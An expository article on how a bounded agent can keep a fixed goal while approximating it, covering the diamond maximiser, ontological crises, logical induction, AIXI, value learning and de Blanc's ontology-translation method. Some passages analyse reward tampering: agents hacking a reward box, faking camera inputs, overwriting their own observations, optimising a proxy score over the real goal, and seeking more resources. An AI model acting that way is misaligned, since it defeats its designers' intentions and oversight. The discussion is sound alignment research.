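# Keeping a goal fixed while approximating what it refers to

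## The gap between a goal and what a limited agent can compute

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The textbook agent works out what each action would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected utility. Real agents, such as people, firms and computer programs, can't do this in full because they have limited time, memory and data. They compare their options using estimates, coarse categories and measurements that stand in for their actual goals. For example, a hospital that wants healthy patients might count readmissions. Writers on agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), decision theory and bounded rationality (the study of choice under limits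 of time and information) disagree about whether such an agent still pursues its original goal or has taken up a different one.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the website Eliezer Yudkowsky started to explain AI safety research, describes an imaginary agent called a diamond maximiser, which is meant to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it is covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal is deliberately dull and precisely defined, so the vagueness of human values can't explain whatever goes wrong.

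A goal's referent is the thing the goal is about, in this case the carbon in the world and its bonds. The intended goal, U, is the utility function stated over the referent itself, here the count of suitably bonded atoms. The approximate goal, Û (read "U-hat"), is the computable stand-in that the agent uses to compare plans. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in which its model describes the world. Pärnpuu distinguishes this computer science sense of the word from the philosophical one, the study of what exists, in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016). In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc treats a goal as a utility function over the possible states in the agent's own ontology. The agent can evaluate only a description of the carbon that the programmer cares about.

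A bounded agent is one with too little time, memory or data to evaluate U exactly. Any agent that lives inside the world it acts on seems certain to be bounded. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is smaller than its environment, and that a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

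### A map with several levels of detail

A one-carat diamond contains roughly 10²² carbon atoms, and a bounded diamond maximiser will not track them one by one. Arbital describes such an agent as having a multi-level map. It would know in principle that an aeroplane consists of atoms, but would model it as having wings or wing shapes. It would think about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. This is sensible, but U counts atoms, and most of the agent's planning, such as how to fly a crew to a mine, happens at a level where no atoms appear.

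Arbital's article states that "there are not yet any proposed formalisms" for how probabilities should work on such a map, even for a reasoner with infinite computing power. The claim is probably about a decade old, since Pärnpuu cited the article in 2016. Demski and Garrabrant made a milder version of the claim in 2019. They describe an agent that has several probabilistic models of the same world at different levels of accuracy, mostly has to use the less accurate ones, and must decide when to switch to a better one. The models may also contradict each other, which could be harmless or could mean that one of them needs revision.

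The claim no longer holds without qualification. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) compared several formal relations between a detailed causal model and a coarser one, but left the approximate case, the usual one in practice, for future work. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) have since recast such relations in category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps.

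This work gives an agent that approximates a useful measure of how badly two levels disagree. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) sets out the standard construction. To predict an intervention's effect in coarse terms, one can either translate the intervention into those terms and run the coarse model, or run the detailed model and translate its result. With an aeroplane, one can set the wing's angle and read off the lift, or simulate the atoms and summarise their motion as lift. The abstraction error is the largest distance between the two predictions, over every choice of which variables to set and which to predict, so an error of zero means the levels agree.

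Schooltink and Zennaro then drop the requirement that the detailed model cover everything in the coarse one. In their example, a coarse model of a forest contains deer and squirrels. One detailed model distinguishes red deer from fallow deer and adds wolves and eagles, while another covers hunting and berry bushes. Each maps into its own part of the coarse model. This is close to the map with wings in one place and atoms in another.

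Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, instead put both levels into a single probability model. Their motivating case is a gas, whose temperature is a fixed function of the energies of its particles. Suppose an instrument reading depends on the average energy plus some noise. The individual energies add no information about the reading once the average is known, and the average adds none once all the energies are known. They show that no ordinary causal graph captures both facts along with the reading's dependence on the gas. Their alternative builds each state of the system from independent background factors and treats any function of those factors, including the average, as a variable like any other.

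Arbital's article set a harder standard for major progress than the existence of a formalism. It required a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) over models with at least two levels. The models must be able to switch between levels, the agent must update them on evidence, and their lower level need only be partly filled in. Causal embeddings supply the partial filling-in, and factored space models supply the probabilities, but both assume that somebody has already chosen the levels. A diamond maximiser would have to discover its levels and decide when an atom-by-atom look is worth the computing time. A more important problem here is that abstraction error compares predictions and does not depend on U. A coarse model with one category for "hard clear stone" could have zero error on every question about drilling and cutting while grouping diamond with something else.

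### Three ways for the approximate goal to miss

"Approximation" covers three separate troubles, which call for different remedies.

An agent may have an exact definition of U but lack the computing power to apply it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true physics of its world and its starting conditions, but can infer their consequences only very approximately. It faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not had time to compute. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. Still, this is the most benign of the three, because the agent is trying to estimate a definite number and more computing can improve its estimate.

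More computing power does not help an agent whose programmers defined U in one ontology while its best model of the world uses another. Arbital's article gives the diamond maximiser unlimited computing power but restricts its hypotheses to universes of classical atoms, as a physicist might have imagined them around 1900. Counting bonds is then trivial, since every hypothesis is a list of atoms. But our universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so no hypothesis represents it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence will probably be that a vast computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the result to the agent's webcam. The agent will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe where it thinks the computer is, even though it has made no arithmetical mistake. According to the article, it is not obvious what the agent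 would actually do in our universe.

De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when an agent's goal is not well defined in its new ontology. This can happen without a revolution in physics. A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, distinguishes not knowing what diamond ultimately consists of from not knowing where the agent's model represents carbon. Re-encoding the model to save computation, which only a bounded agent has reason to do, can cause the second problem, and the tutorial expects this to happen long before the agent discovers anything about quarks.

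A commenter on the Arbital article thinks much of the difficulty in the diamond example comes from the example itself. It leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which the commenter says nobody would seriously propose for a real system. An agent that had learned from perception what a "programmer" is could find programmers the same way under a new physics, or its beliefs about them would adjust along with its other beliefs. This is a good argument against hard-coding goals. But the commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, and relying on learning to solve it introduces another problem.

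That trouble arises when nobody writes U down and the agent fits Û to a finite set of examples. The tutorial poses an open question about which labelled data would pick out diamonds, and no other white sparkly things, even once an agent starts maximising the resulting concept. Photographs of diamonds alone are not enough, because the label could refer to any of the photographs' causes, including the stone, the light coming off it, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. More computation on the same photographs would not resolve this ambiguity. The agent needs other examples or an assumption that favours one concept over the others.

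A working agent would have all of these problems at once. Pärnpuu similarly argues that "ontology identification problem" is an umbrella term, and divides the problem into changes in a model's level of detail and changes in context, with different methods for each.

### A cheap assay and a lookalike stone

Suppose the agent cannot count bonds and relies on a simple test that scores a batch of stone on hardness and sparkle. It has two plans. The figures are in tonnes of diamond.

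| Plan | Assay score (Û) | True value (U) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| B | 12 | 2 | +10 |

Plan B mostly makes a lookalike stone that the assay registers as diamond. An agent that relies on the assay picks B and makes 8 tonnes less diamond than it could have. (Choosing the plan with the highest score also tends to favour plans whose scores are too high.) So far, we can't tell from the agent's behaviour what its goal is.

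Now a geologist warns the agent about the lookalike. Suppose first that the agent treats the assay as evidence about diamonds. If it gives the warning a probability p of being correct, and expects 2 tonnes from B if the warning is correct and 12 if it is not, then B's expected yield is 12 − 10p tonnes. Plan A's is 9 tonnes, if the agent takes that score at face value, so it switches to A once p exceeds 0.3. The agent also has a reason to investigate before p gets that high. At p = 0.2 it still prefers B, with an expected 10 tonnes, but a reliable test of the stone would let it use B if the stone is real and A if it is not. With the test, the expected yield is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.4 tonnes, so the agent would give up as much as 1.4 tonnes of diamond for it.

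Another agent treats the assay score as the goal. It can believe everything the geologist says and continue with B, because the assay will still read 12. It also wouldn't pay anything for a better test.

We can tell the agents apart only by how they respond to information that Û and U diverge, because before the warning they had the same Û, made the same choice and were off by the same 10 tonnes. An agent that changes its plan was mistaken about its goal, while one that accepts the information and keeps its plan has replaced the goal with the score. Keeping the plan isn't enough to show this, since an agent that puts p at 0.1 will also reasonably stay with B, and an agent whose ontology can't distinguish diamond from its lookalike can't take in the warning. An agent that passes the test can still do badly, since both agents produce 2 tonnes when there is no geologist to warn them.

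An agent can resist tampering and still fail this test. Demski and Garrabrant, drawing on Daniel Dewey, imagine a box that issues rewards. An agent told to get high output from the box has a motive to hack it. An agent that uses the box to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans does not, because a plan to hack the box would not score highly. But if the box contains the cheap assay, the second agent still manufactures the lookalike, unless it also treats the box's evaluations as open to correction. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent of this design can keep learning about U over time, which is what would allow it to pass the test.

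### Goals about the agent's own input

One famous design escapes the whole question. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, receives an observation o and a numerical reward r after each action a. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant give, with T for a universal computer, it chooses its action at step k by

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, T(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

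Each q is a program that could be turning the agent's actions into its observations and rewards. A program ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so short programs count for more. AIXI considers every program that fits its experience and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a final step m. (No computer could run this; its place is in theory.)

The formula counts only rewards as value, and rewards arrive on an input channel. As de Blanc observes, the set of possible input sequences stays the same however much the rest of the ontology changes, so the goal never needs translating. AIXI can be wrong about which rewards are coming, but not about what a reward stands for, because to AIXI a reward stands for nothing further. The geologist's warning affects AIXI's choices only as a forecast of future input.

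The drawback is that the goal is no longer about the world. Arbital's article considers how to make AIXI maximise diamonds instead, and finds no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam well. Having the agent maximise pictures of diamonds doesn't work either, because it can arrange for something to hold pictures in front of the camera. De Blanc rejects this approach for much the same reason, arguing that builders of agents care about changes in the environment, and that a reward signal is a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes to define utility over a model of the environment that the agent learns, so that it has no incentive to delude itself. This makes the goal about something outside the agent again, but it requires some assumptions about the environment. It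 also brings back the problem of finding diamonds in a model that nobody wrote by hand.

Proposed answers take different approaches. One keeps U as a fixed definition and treats everything the agent computes as an estimate of it. De Blanc's translates the utility function from the old ontology into the new one. Another lets the agent value coarse states directly, so that discoveries at a finer level need not change the goal. A more deflationary view is that an old goal may not settle questions about distinctions it does not include. *Natural Latents* (2025) examines conditions under which a latent variable, a quantity inferred rather than observed directly, is guaranteed to carry over from one ontology to another. Work on approximate planning examines how much value the agent loses by taking shortcuts, but does not address the identity of the goal. Some proposals assume that Û will be wrong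 somewhere and limit how hard the agent optimises it.

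## The goal as a fixed definition that the agent estimates

Suppose an agent wins £10 if it correctly names the trillionth decimal digit of pi. The agent has not computed the digit, so it gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1, and any guess is worth £1 in expectation. Then someone with a reliable partial result tells it that the digit is even. Each even digit now has a probability of 0.2, so guessing one is worth £2 in expectation. Once the agent finishes the computation, it names the right digit and collects £10. Its estimates changed twice, but the payoff rule stayed the same.

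On the fixed-definition view, the designers of any bounded agent can state its goal U once, over its referent. The agent may never be able to evaluate U exactly, but it can form an expectation of U for each plan, called Û. Û is a belief about U and changes for the same reasons as other beliefs. This is why the agent should listen to the geologist who warns it about the lookalike stone, and why it should pay for a better test. It also has no reason to tamper with U. If its current estimate is poor, it can think for longer, whereas rewriting U would only change what it is estimating.

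But standard Bayesian theory requires the agent to be as sure of the true digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent can't give the digit a probability of 0.1.

### Beliefs about facts nobody has computed

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent must buy or sell shares at its stated price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover proves more and more sentences. Traders are algorithms that place orders based on the prices. Roughly, the logical induction criterion is that no trader running in polynomial time (a standard measure of efficient computation) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

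If the agent always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit without knowing what is true. If the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 80 cents, a trader who buys both makes 20 cents either way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, calls it a "partial solution". For any theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. The algorithm that produces these prices combines the traders into one firm, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the firm can make almost nothing.

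A reasoner that meets the criterion is a logical inductor, and it can learn patterns before it can check individual cases. For example, if the digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. Or suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to be confident by day n that the output on input n is one of the three, however long the program takes to run. An agent that cannot evaluate U could likewise learn patterns in the values of plans.

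Choosing between plans takes expected values as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably picks out a single number, such as "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise". The value of U for a particular plan, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, can be a variable of this kind. With X for the variable and P for the inductor's probabilities, its expectation on day n is

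$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{P}_n(X > i/n)$$

On day 4, for example, the agent might give probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the plan's value being above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Its expectation is then 2.4 ÷ 4, or 0.6. The more familiar method, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, can go wrong because an inductor that has not yet worked out that X has only one value may put high probability on several, and the total could then be more than 1.

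Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these expectations converge and that the limiting probabilities are fully consistent. Inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones, which an agent needs to do if it is to keep U fixed while improving its estimates of U over time. If the agent keeps learning the true values of past plans, the average error in its estimates goes to zero. Without this feedback, the average error repeatedly gets close to zero but may not stay there.

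These results do not cover any single day's estimate. Someone could set all of an inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, and the whole sequence would still meet the criterion. The 10% result concerns the long run of digits, so an inductor might give absurd odds on the trillionth digit on the day of the bet.

The agent cannot calculate how long to wait for good estimates either. Suppose a program could name, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the named day. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually fail this check. No program can decide provability in general, so no program can name these days. An agent may therefore know that its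 estimate of U will converge without knowing how far off the estimate is now. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the sentences that bear on a decision, so it does not determine when further computation is worthwhile. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

There is a further difficulty if the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentence on which U depends. The inductor's probability for that sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1, and its expectation of U settles on an average over the consistent possibilities. Two inductors may settle on different averages. Someone who holds the fixed-definition view must then either maintain that there is still a fact for the estimates to be about or avoid definitions of this kind. (Whether U must be computable at all is a separate dispute.)

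### Where the definition comes from

Mathematicians have already defined pi, but somebody would have to write a definition of diamond or human welfare that an agent could use. Proposals of this type differ in how much the designers define and how much the agent has to find out.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* leaves the model of the world to the agent and gives it a specification to match against the model. The specification can include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. One example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a model, finds the parts of it that fit "John Smith" and his "health", and works out how likely he is to be healthy given its history h of actions and observations. In general, its utility for h is

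$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where q is the learned model and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. This is an expectation over what the agent cannot see, as the fixed-definition view requires.

Hibbard tests the idea on a small artificial world. Three on–off variables follow a fixed sequence, with a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent normally sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. An agent with a goal about its observations could do this to give itself perfect scores. Hibbard's agent has no reason to, because each step without real observations makes its guess about the third variable less reliable. This incentive to keep observing depends on the random deviations. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the sequence could stop looking without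 any loss.

The specification in this example is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits it. If none or two did, the agent would not know what to estimate. Hibbard accepts this and expects designers to know enough about the world to write specifications that fit. The variable that fits may also change as the agent learns. The agent could be correcting a mistake about the original referent or moving to a different one. The specification's wording is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires something else.

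Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* removes the matching step by defining utility over every computable environment in advance. Mennen replaces the rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility that depends on the program q itself and on the agent's actions, so the quantity to maximise contains

$$\sum_{q} U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where the sum covers the programs that fit a given sequence of observations. A program determines everything that happens in its world, including what the agent never observes, so fooling the camera gains nothing. The agent only has to estimate which program describes its world. No discovery of a computable physics can cause an ontological crisis, because U already has a value for that program. All the difficulty moves to writing U. For diamonds, U would have to contain the general rule for reading programs that Arbital's article could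 not find.

This goal is also less clearly about the world than it looks. For each possible history, we can average U over the programs that fit it, using the agent's own weights. The result is a function of inputs and outputs alone, and an agent that maximised it would make exactly the same choices. So we cannot tell from the agent's choices alone that Û is a belief about U. Whether it is depends on the agent's design, and the difference matters when somebody corrects the agent's prior. In Mennen's design, the correction leaves the goal unchanged, while the averaged function still has the old prior built into it.

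Hibbard's and Mennen's proposals both require designers to know what they want well enough to specify it. In Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal for value learning, the agent is uncertain about the utility function itself. Hibbard reports that Dewey was worried about agents that secure their reward without achieving their designers' goals. In Dewey's proposal, the designers instead supply a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for how evidence affects the probability of each. The agent maximises the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities.

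Suppose the diamond maximiser gives probability p to "count the bonded carbon" and 1 − p to "maximise the assay score", and values a tonne of bonded carbon and a point on the assay equally. Plan A produces 10 tonnes and scores 9 on the assay, so its expected value is 9 + p. Plan B produces 2 tonnes and scores 12, so its expected value is 12 − 10p. The agent prefers A once p exceeds about 0.27. Inspecting the lookalike stone won't help, because the agent already knows all about it and is uncertain only about what it should value. Evidence about its designers might help. The rule that connects evidence to candidate functions stays fixed, and if that rule is bad, more evidence can make the agent more confident in the wrong function.

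Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a procedure for working out what is valuable instead of specifying the values. Paul Christiano's 2012 formalisation defines such a procedure mathematically. It starts with detailed data about a person's brain and uses a prior that favours simple programs to identify a model of the process that produced the data. The agent's goal, U, is the utility function that this simulated person would eventually write down if given a virtual environment with vast computing power and plenty of time to think. Once the data and the rules are fixed, U is as definite as a digit of pi, even if nobody runs the process. The agent has to estimate U by reasoning about what the person would conclude.

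Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question–answer counterfactual interval, uses an actual stretch of history instead of a reconstructed brain. A person receives a file containing a question and, after a set interval such as a day, produces a file containing an answer. The formal definition locates the two files within programs that could be our universe, replaces the question with a different one, and takes the answer the person would have given. Each answer can supply the next question, so a chain of intervals allows much longer deliberation about what the agent should do. The agent has to estimate which program is our universe, where the files are in it, and how the person would have answered.

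Logical induction helps least with these last two proposals, although they rely most heavily on reasoning about uncomputed facts. Nobody will ever compute the true value of a past plan, so the agent gets no feedback, and only the weaker result about average error could apply. The definition may also be wrong. If the simplest program that reproduces the brain data is not a faithful model of the person, U is still whatever that program would output, and an agent that estimated U perfectly would not do what its designers intended.

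### When the agent's model is wrong

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard concedes that a utility function computed from a learned model is an approximation, because the agent has a limited history to learn from and limited resources for computing the model. Hibbard contrasts this approximation with an ideal utility function that expresses the designers' true intention, and calls it "a possible source of AI behavior that violates its design intention".

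The concession is compatible with the fixed-definition view, since an agent that bets on a digit of pi can also lose. But Hibbard's agent only partly allows for its own error, because it computes utility from the single most probable model and discards the rest. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the geologist's warning about plan B being right. In its most probable model the stone is real, so it values B at 12 tonnes and chooses it. If it had kept both models, it would have valued B at 8 tonnes and chosen plan A, which it expects to yield 9. It also sees no point in paying for a test, because the only model it uses treats the stone as certainly real. For its approximation to work as a belief about U, an agent has to keep track of its uncertainty, which takes more computing.

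Hibbard expects an agent with limited resources to seek more of them, because better approximations would help it maximise its utility. The agent cannot calculate what it would conclude with more computing power, since the calculation would require that extra power. But it can learn from its own record how value has risen with resources, much as a researcher can predict a chess program's rating from how far ahead it searches. However, the agent scores this record with a utility function that depends on its model, and the model includes the record. Hibbard suggests avoiding this circularity by using a model from an earlier time step. Any mistake in that older model about what counts as valuable then also affects how the agent measures its progress.

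### Goals with no expected value

De Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) that sometimes the agent has no finite expected utility to approximate. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and has a utility function with no upper limit. If a program can find outcomes with guaranteed utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the same holds for negative utilities, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

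The proof compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast utilities can rise. In a prior like AIXI's, each extra bit in a program halves its weight. But the largest number that programs of a given length can output grows faster than any computable function of that length. A hypothesis with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and utility 2¹⁰⁰⁰ adds 2⁹⁰⁰ to the expectation. De Blanc shows that infinitely many hypotheses add at least 1 each, so the sum doesn't converge. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these hypotheses fit whatever the agent has seen.

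This is a problem for the diamond maximiser, whose goal sets no limit on the amount of diamond. Every outcome has a definite value, but the agent has no finite expected values for comparing its plans. De Blanc's theorem concerns utility functions over perceptions. He calls this assumption philosophically questionable and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. Defining utility over the world instead doesn't remove the difficulty. Mennen points out that the sum over programs might not converge if U is unbounded, and so assumes that U is bounded.

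Hibbard also keeps utility between 0 and 1. This solves the mathematical problem, but it changes the goal. Suppose the designers score d tonnes of diamond as d/(d + K), for a constant K that they choose. The agent will prefer a certain K tonnes, which scores 0.5, to a 40% chance of any larger amount, because no amount can score more than 1. An agent that simply counted tonnes would take the gamble for any amount over 2.5K. The bounded function replaces the original U, and the agent could not have got from one to the other by computing more.

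An agent with an infinite lifetime can do badly even if its goal is bounded and it knows that goal exactly. In one of Mennen's examples, an agent that acts at step n gets a utility of 1 − 1/n, while one that never acts gets 0. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent waits for ever and gets 0. Mennen rules this out by assuming that U is continuous, roughly meaning that actions far enough in the future make almost no difference.

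Hibbard's other reply is that infinite sets don't belong in the theory. He argues that, under current physics, the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits. If an agent considers only finite worlds below a fixed size, its expected utility is a finite sum, and it could in principle compute the answer to every question about its utility. That would also remove the undecidable cases that cause problems for logical induction. But the agent has to be certain of the limit, since de Blanc's result applies again if it gives some probability to every computable environment and its utility is unbounded. Unlikely hypotheses can also dominate a finite sum. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁸⁰ tonnes adds 10⁶⁰ tonnes to the expectation, which is more than a guaranteed 10⁵⁰ tonnes.

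### A world too complex to simulate

AIXI considers every computable world, so if the real world is computable, a program that simulates it is among AIXI's hypotheses. (Even then, AIXI reliably learns to predict only the value of the actions it takes, and its estimates for untried plans can stay wrong.) A bounded agent is part of a world that may require at least as much computing as the agent can do. If it considers only programs it can run, none of them simulates the world's true state, so the agent applies U only to simpler worlds that predict its observations well.

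Good predictions, like a low abstraction error, do not guarantee good estimates of U. Two models might predict every camera image equally well while one has diamonds in a sealed vault and the other has glass. The agent can't tell them apart by collecting more images, and it may settle on the wrong model because that model is simpler. This is more damaging to the fixed-definition view than ordinary error, since the agent can improve its predictions indefinitely without improving its estimate of U.

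If U changes only slightly when the model changes slightly, a model that is nearly right about the world is also nearly right about value. This assumption is plausible for some goals, but the two models of the vault predict the same camera images and disagree completely about the diamond. The assumption helps only if "slightly" refers to differences that matter to U, and the agent's observations may not reveal those.

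Logical induction suggests a better reply, because an inductor can have beliefs about a program without running it. The agent could consider an exact statement of the laws of physics and treat its coarse models as evidence about what those laws imply. Its hypotheses would then include a description of the true world, even though it could never simulate that world. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their market could set prices for the bits of a webcam image alongside mathematical sentences, so that one system learned about both, but they leave this to future work. Such an agent would still have no bound on its error for any particular plan. It would also need a definition of U that identifies diamond in the laws it comes to believe, but its designers may have written the definition in terms of classical atoms.

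## Translating a goal from an old model of the world to a new one

Suppose an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of classical atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. De Blanc uses this example to introduce ontological crises. The agent's beliefs have improved, but it can't plan until it knows what its goal means in the new ontology. De Blanc proposes finding a map between the two ontologies and using it to translate the utility function. On this view, the goal survives if the map is principled, meaning that it depends on how the two models work rather than how their states are labeled.

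De Blanc expects designers to do this before anyone switches the agent on. They would define utility on one ontology that they understand, and a program would translate it to every other ontology in some family. The agent would then have a utility for every model it might come to believe. This resembles a fixed definition of U, except that the designers write only one piece of it by hand.

### Matching states by what they predict

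The method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The next state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the current state. Both can involve chance. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A lists the probability of each reading in each state. The old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have the same actions and readings but may have different numbers of states.

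The map, φ, goes from new states to old ones. This may seem backwards, but U can only score old states, so the agent has to ask which old state a new one corresponds to. φ is stochastic, meaning that its answer is a probability distribution. The utility of a new state s is then an average over old states t:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

For example, a new state that corresponds equally to an old state worth 0 and an old state worth 10 is worth 5.

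De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He argues that this last requirement matters in practice because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. Expecting a resemblance is reasonable for two maps of a building, but less clearly so for a model of classical atoms and a model of quantum fields.

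To find φ, the method also fits a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. Together the maps should let either model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. If the agent translates a state in the new model into the old ontology, works out the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would by using the new model directly. The same should hold for a round trip that starts from the old model, and the two models' sensor readings should match after translation.

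The method measures disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution over some outcomes and Q is an approximation, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same. If something is certain to happen and Q gives it a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.69. If Q gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 2.3, and if Q rules it out, the divergence is infinite. To compare two matrices, the method adds up the divergences of their columns, each of which is a probability distribution. It chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total

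$$\sum_x \left[ D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows the paper's prose.)

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

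He searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and makes small changes that reduce the total. Different starts led to different local optima, so he kept the best of ten runs. The table gives φ from that run and the translated values of two goals. The goal of standing at the right end is his. The other, which assigns values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four old cells, is added here to show how translation affects a goal that comes in degrees.

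| New cell | Old cell, according to φ | Value if only the right end counts | Value if old cells are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The right end keeps its value because the sensor readings identify it. In both models, only the rightmost cell gives the reading "right end". If φ matched new cell 5 to old cell 4 with probability q, the translated model would predict that reading with probability q. This would add −ln q to the total, which is zero only if q is 1. Matching new cell 4 partly to the old right end would also increase the total, because the agent would expect a reading that never occurs there. This rules out the other answer, which de Blanc considers with some reluctance, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor turned out to be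 longer.

The fit is much worse in the middle. Suppose the agent steps left from new cell 3 to new cell 2. If it translates its starting position into the old model, makes the prediction there and translates back, it gives new cell 2 a probability of only about 0.35 and the left end 0.51. De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair for the ends, but new cell 3 maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276. An agent whose goal was to stand in the second of the four old cells would value new cell 2 at 1 and new cell 3 at about 0.5. That is a sensible compromise, though the original goal does not imply that new cell 3 is half as good.

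### Where the map can go wrong

An early critic of the method argued that it gives the agent a utility function it wouldn't want. Suppose the old model has ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent wants to get as far along as possible, so U(x) = x. It then finds that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ divides the new position by ten and rounds down, the translated utility rises only once every ten positions, though the agent presumably wanted it to rise at every one. Positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90.

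One reply to the critic was that φ is stochastic and need not round. It could match position 34 to old position 3 with probability 0.6 and old position 4 with probability 0.4, making it worth 3.4. The corridor supports this reply, since the values in the table's last column rise at every step. But the reply shows only that φ can produce a slope, and nothing in the total favors a φ that does. The line of a hundred positions may also be a harder case than the corridor, because if one action moves the agent by one position in each model, it crosses a tenth of the old line but a hundredth of the new one. De Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among his unsolved problems.

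The critic proposed starting with a prior over utility functions and choosing the most probable one that agrees with U on average. In the example, the average over new positions 30 to 39 must be 3, and a prior that favours smooth functions would give something like x/10 − 0.45. The critic accepted that the designer would have to supply the prior, which amounts to a preference about how to extend one's preferences.

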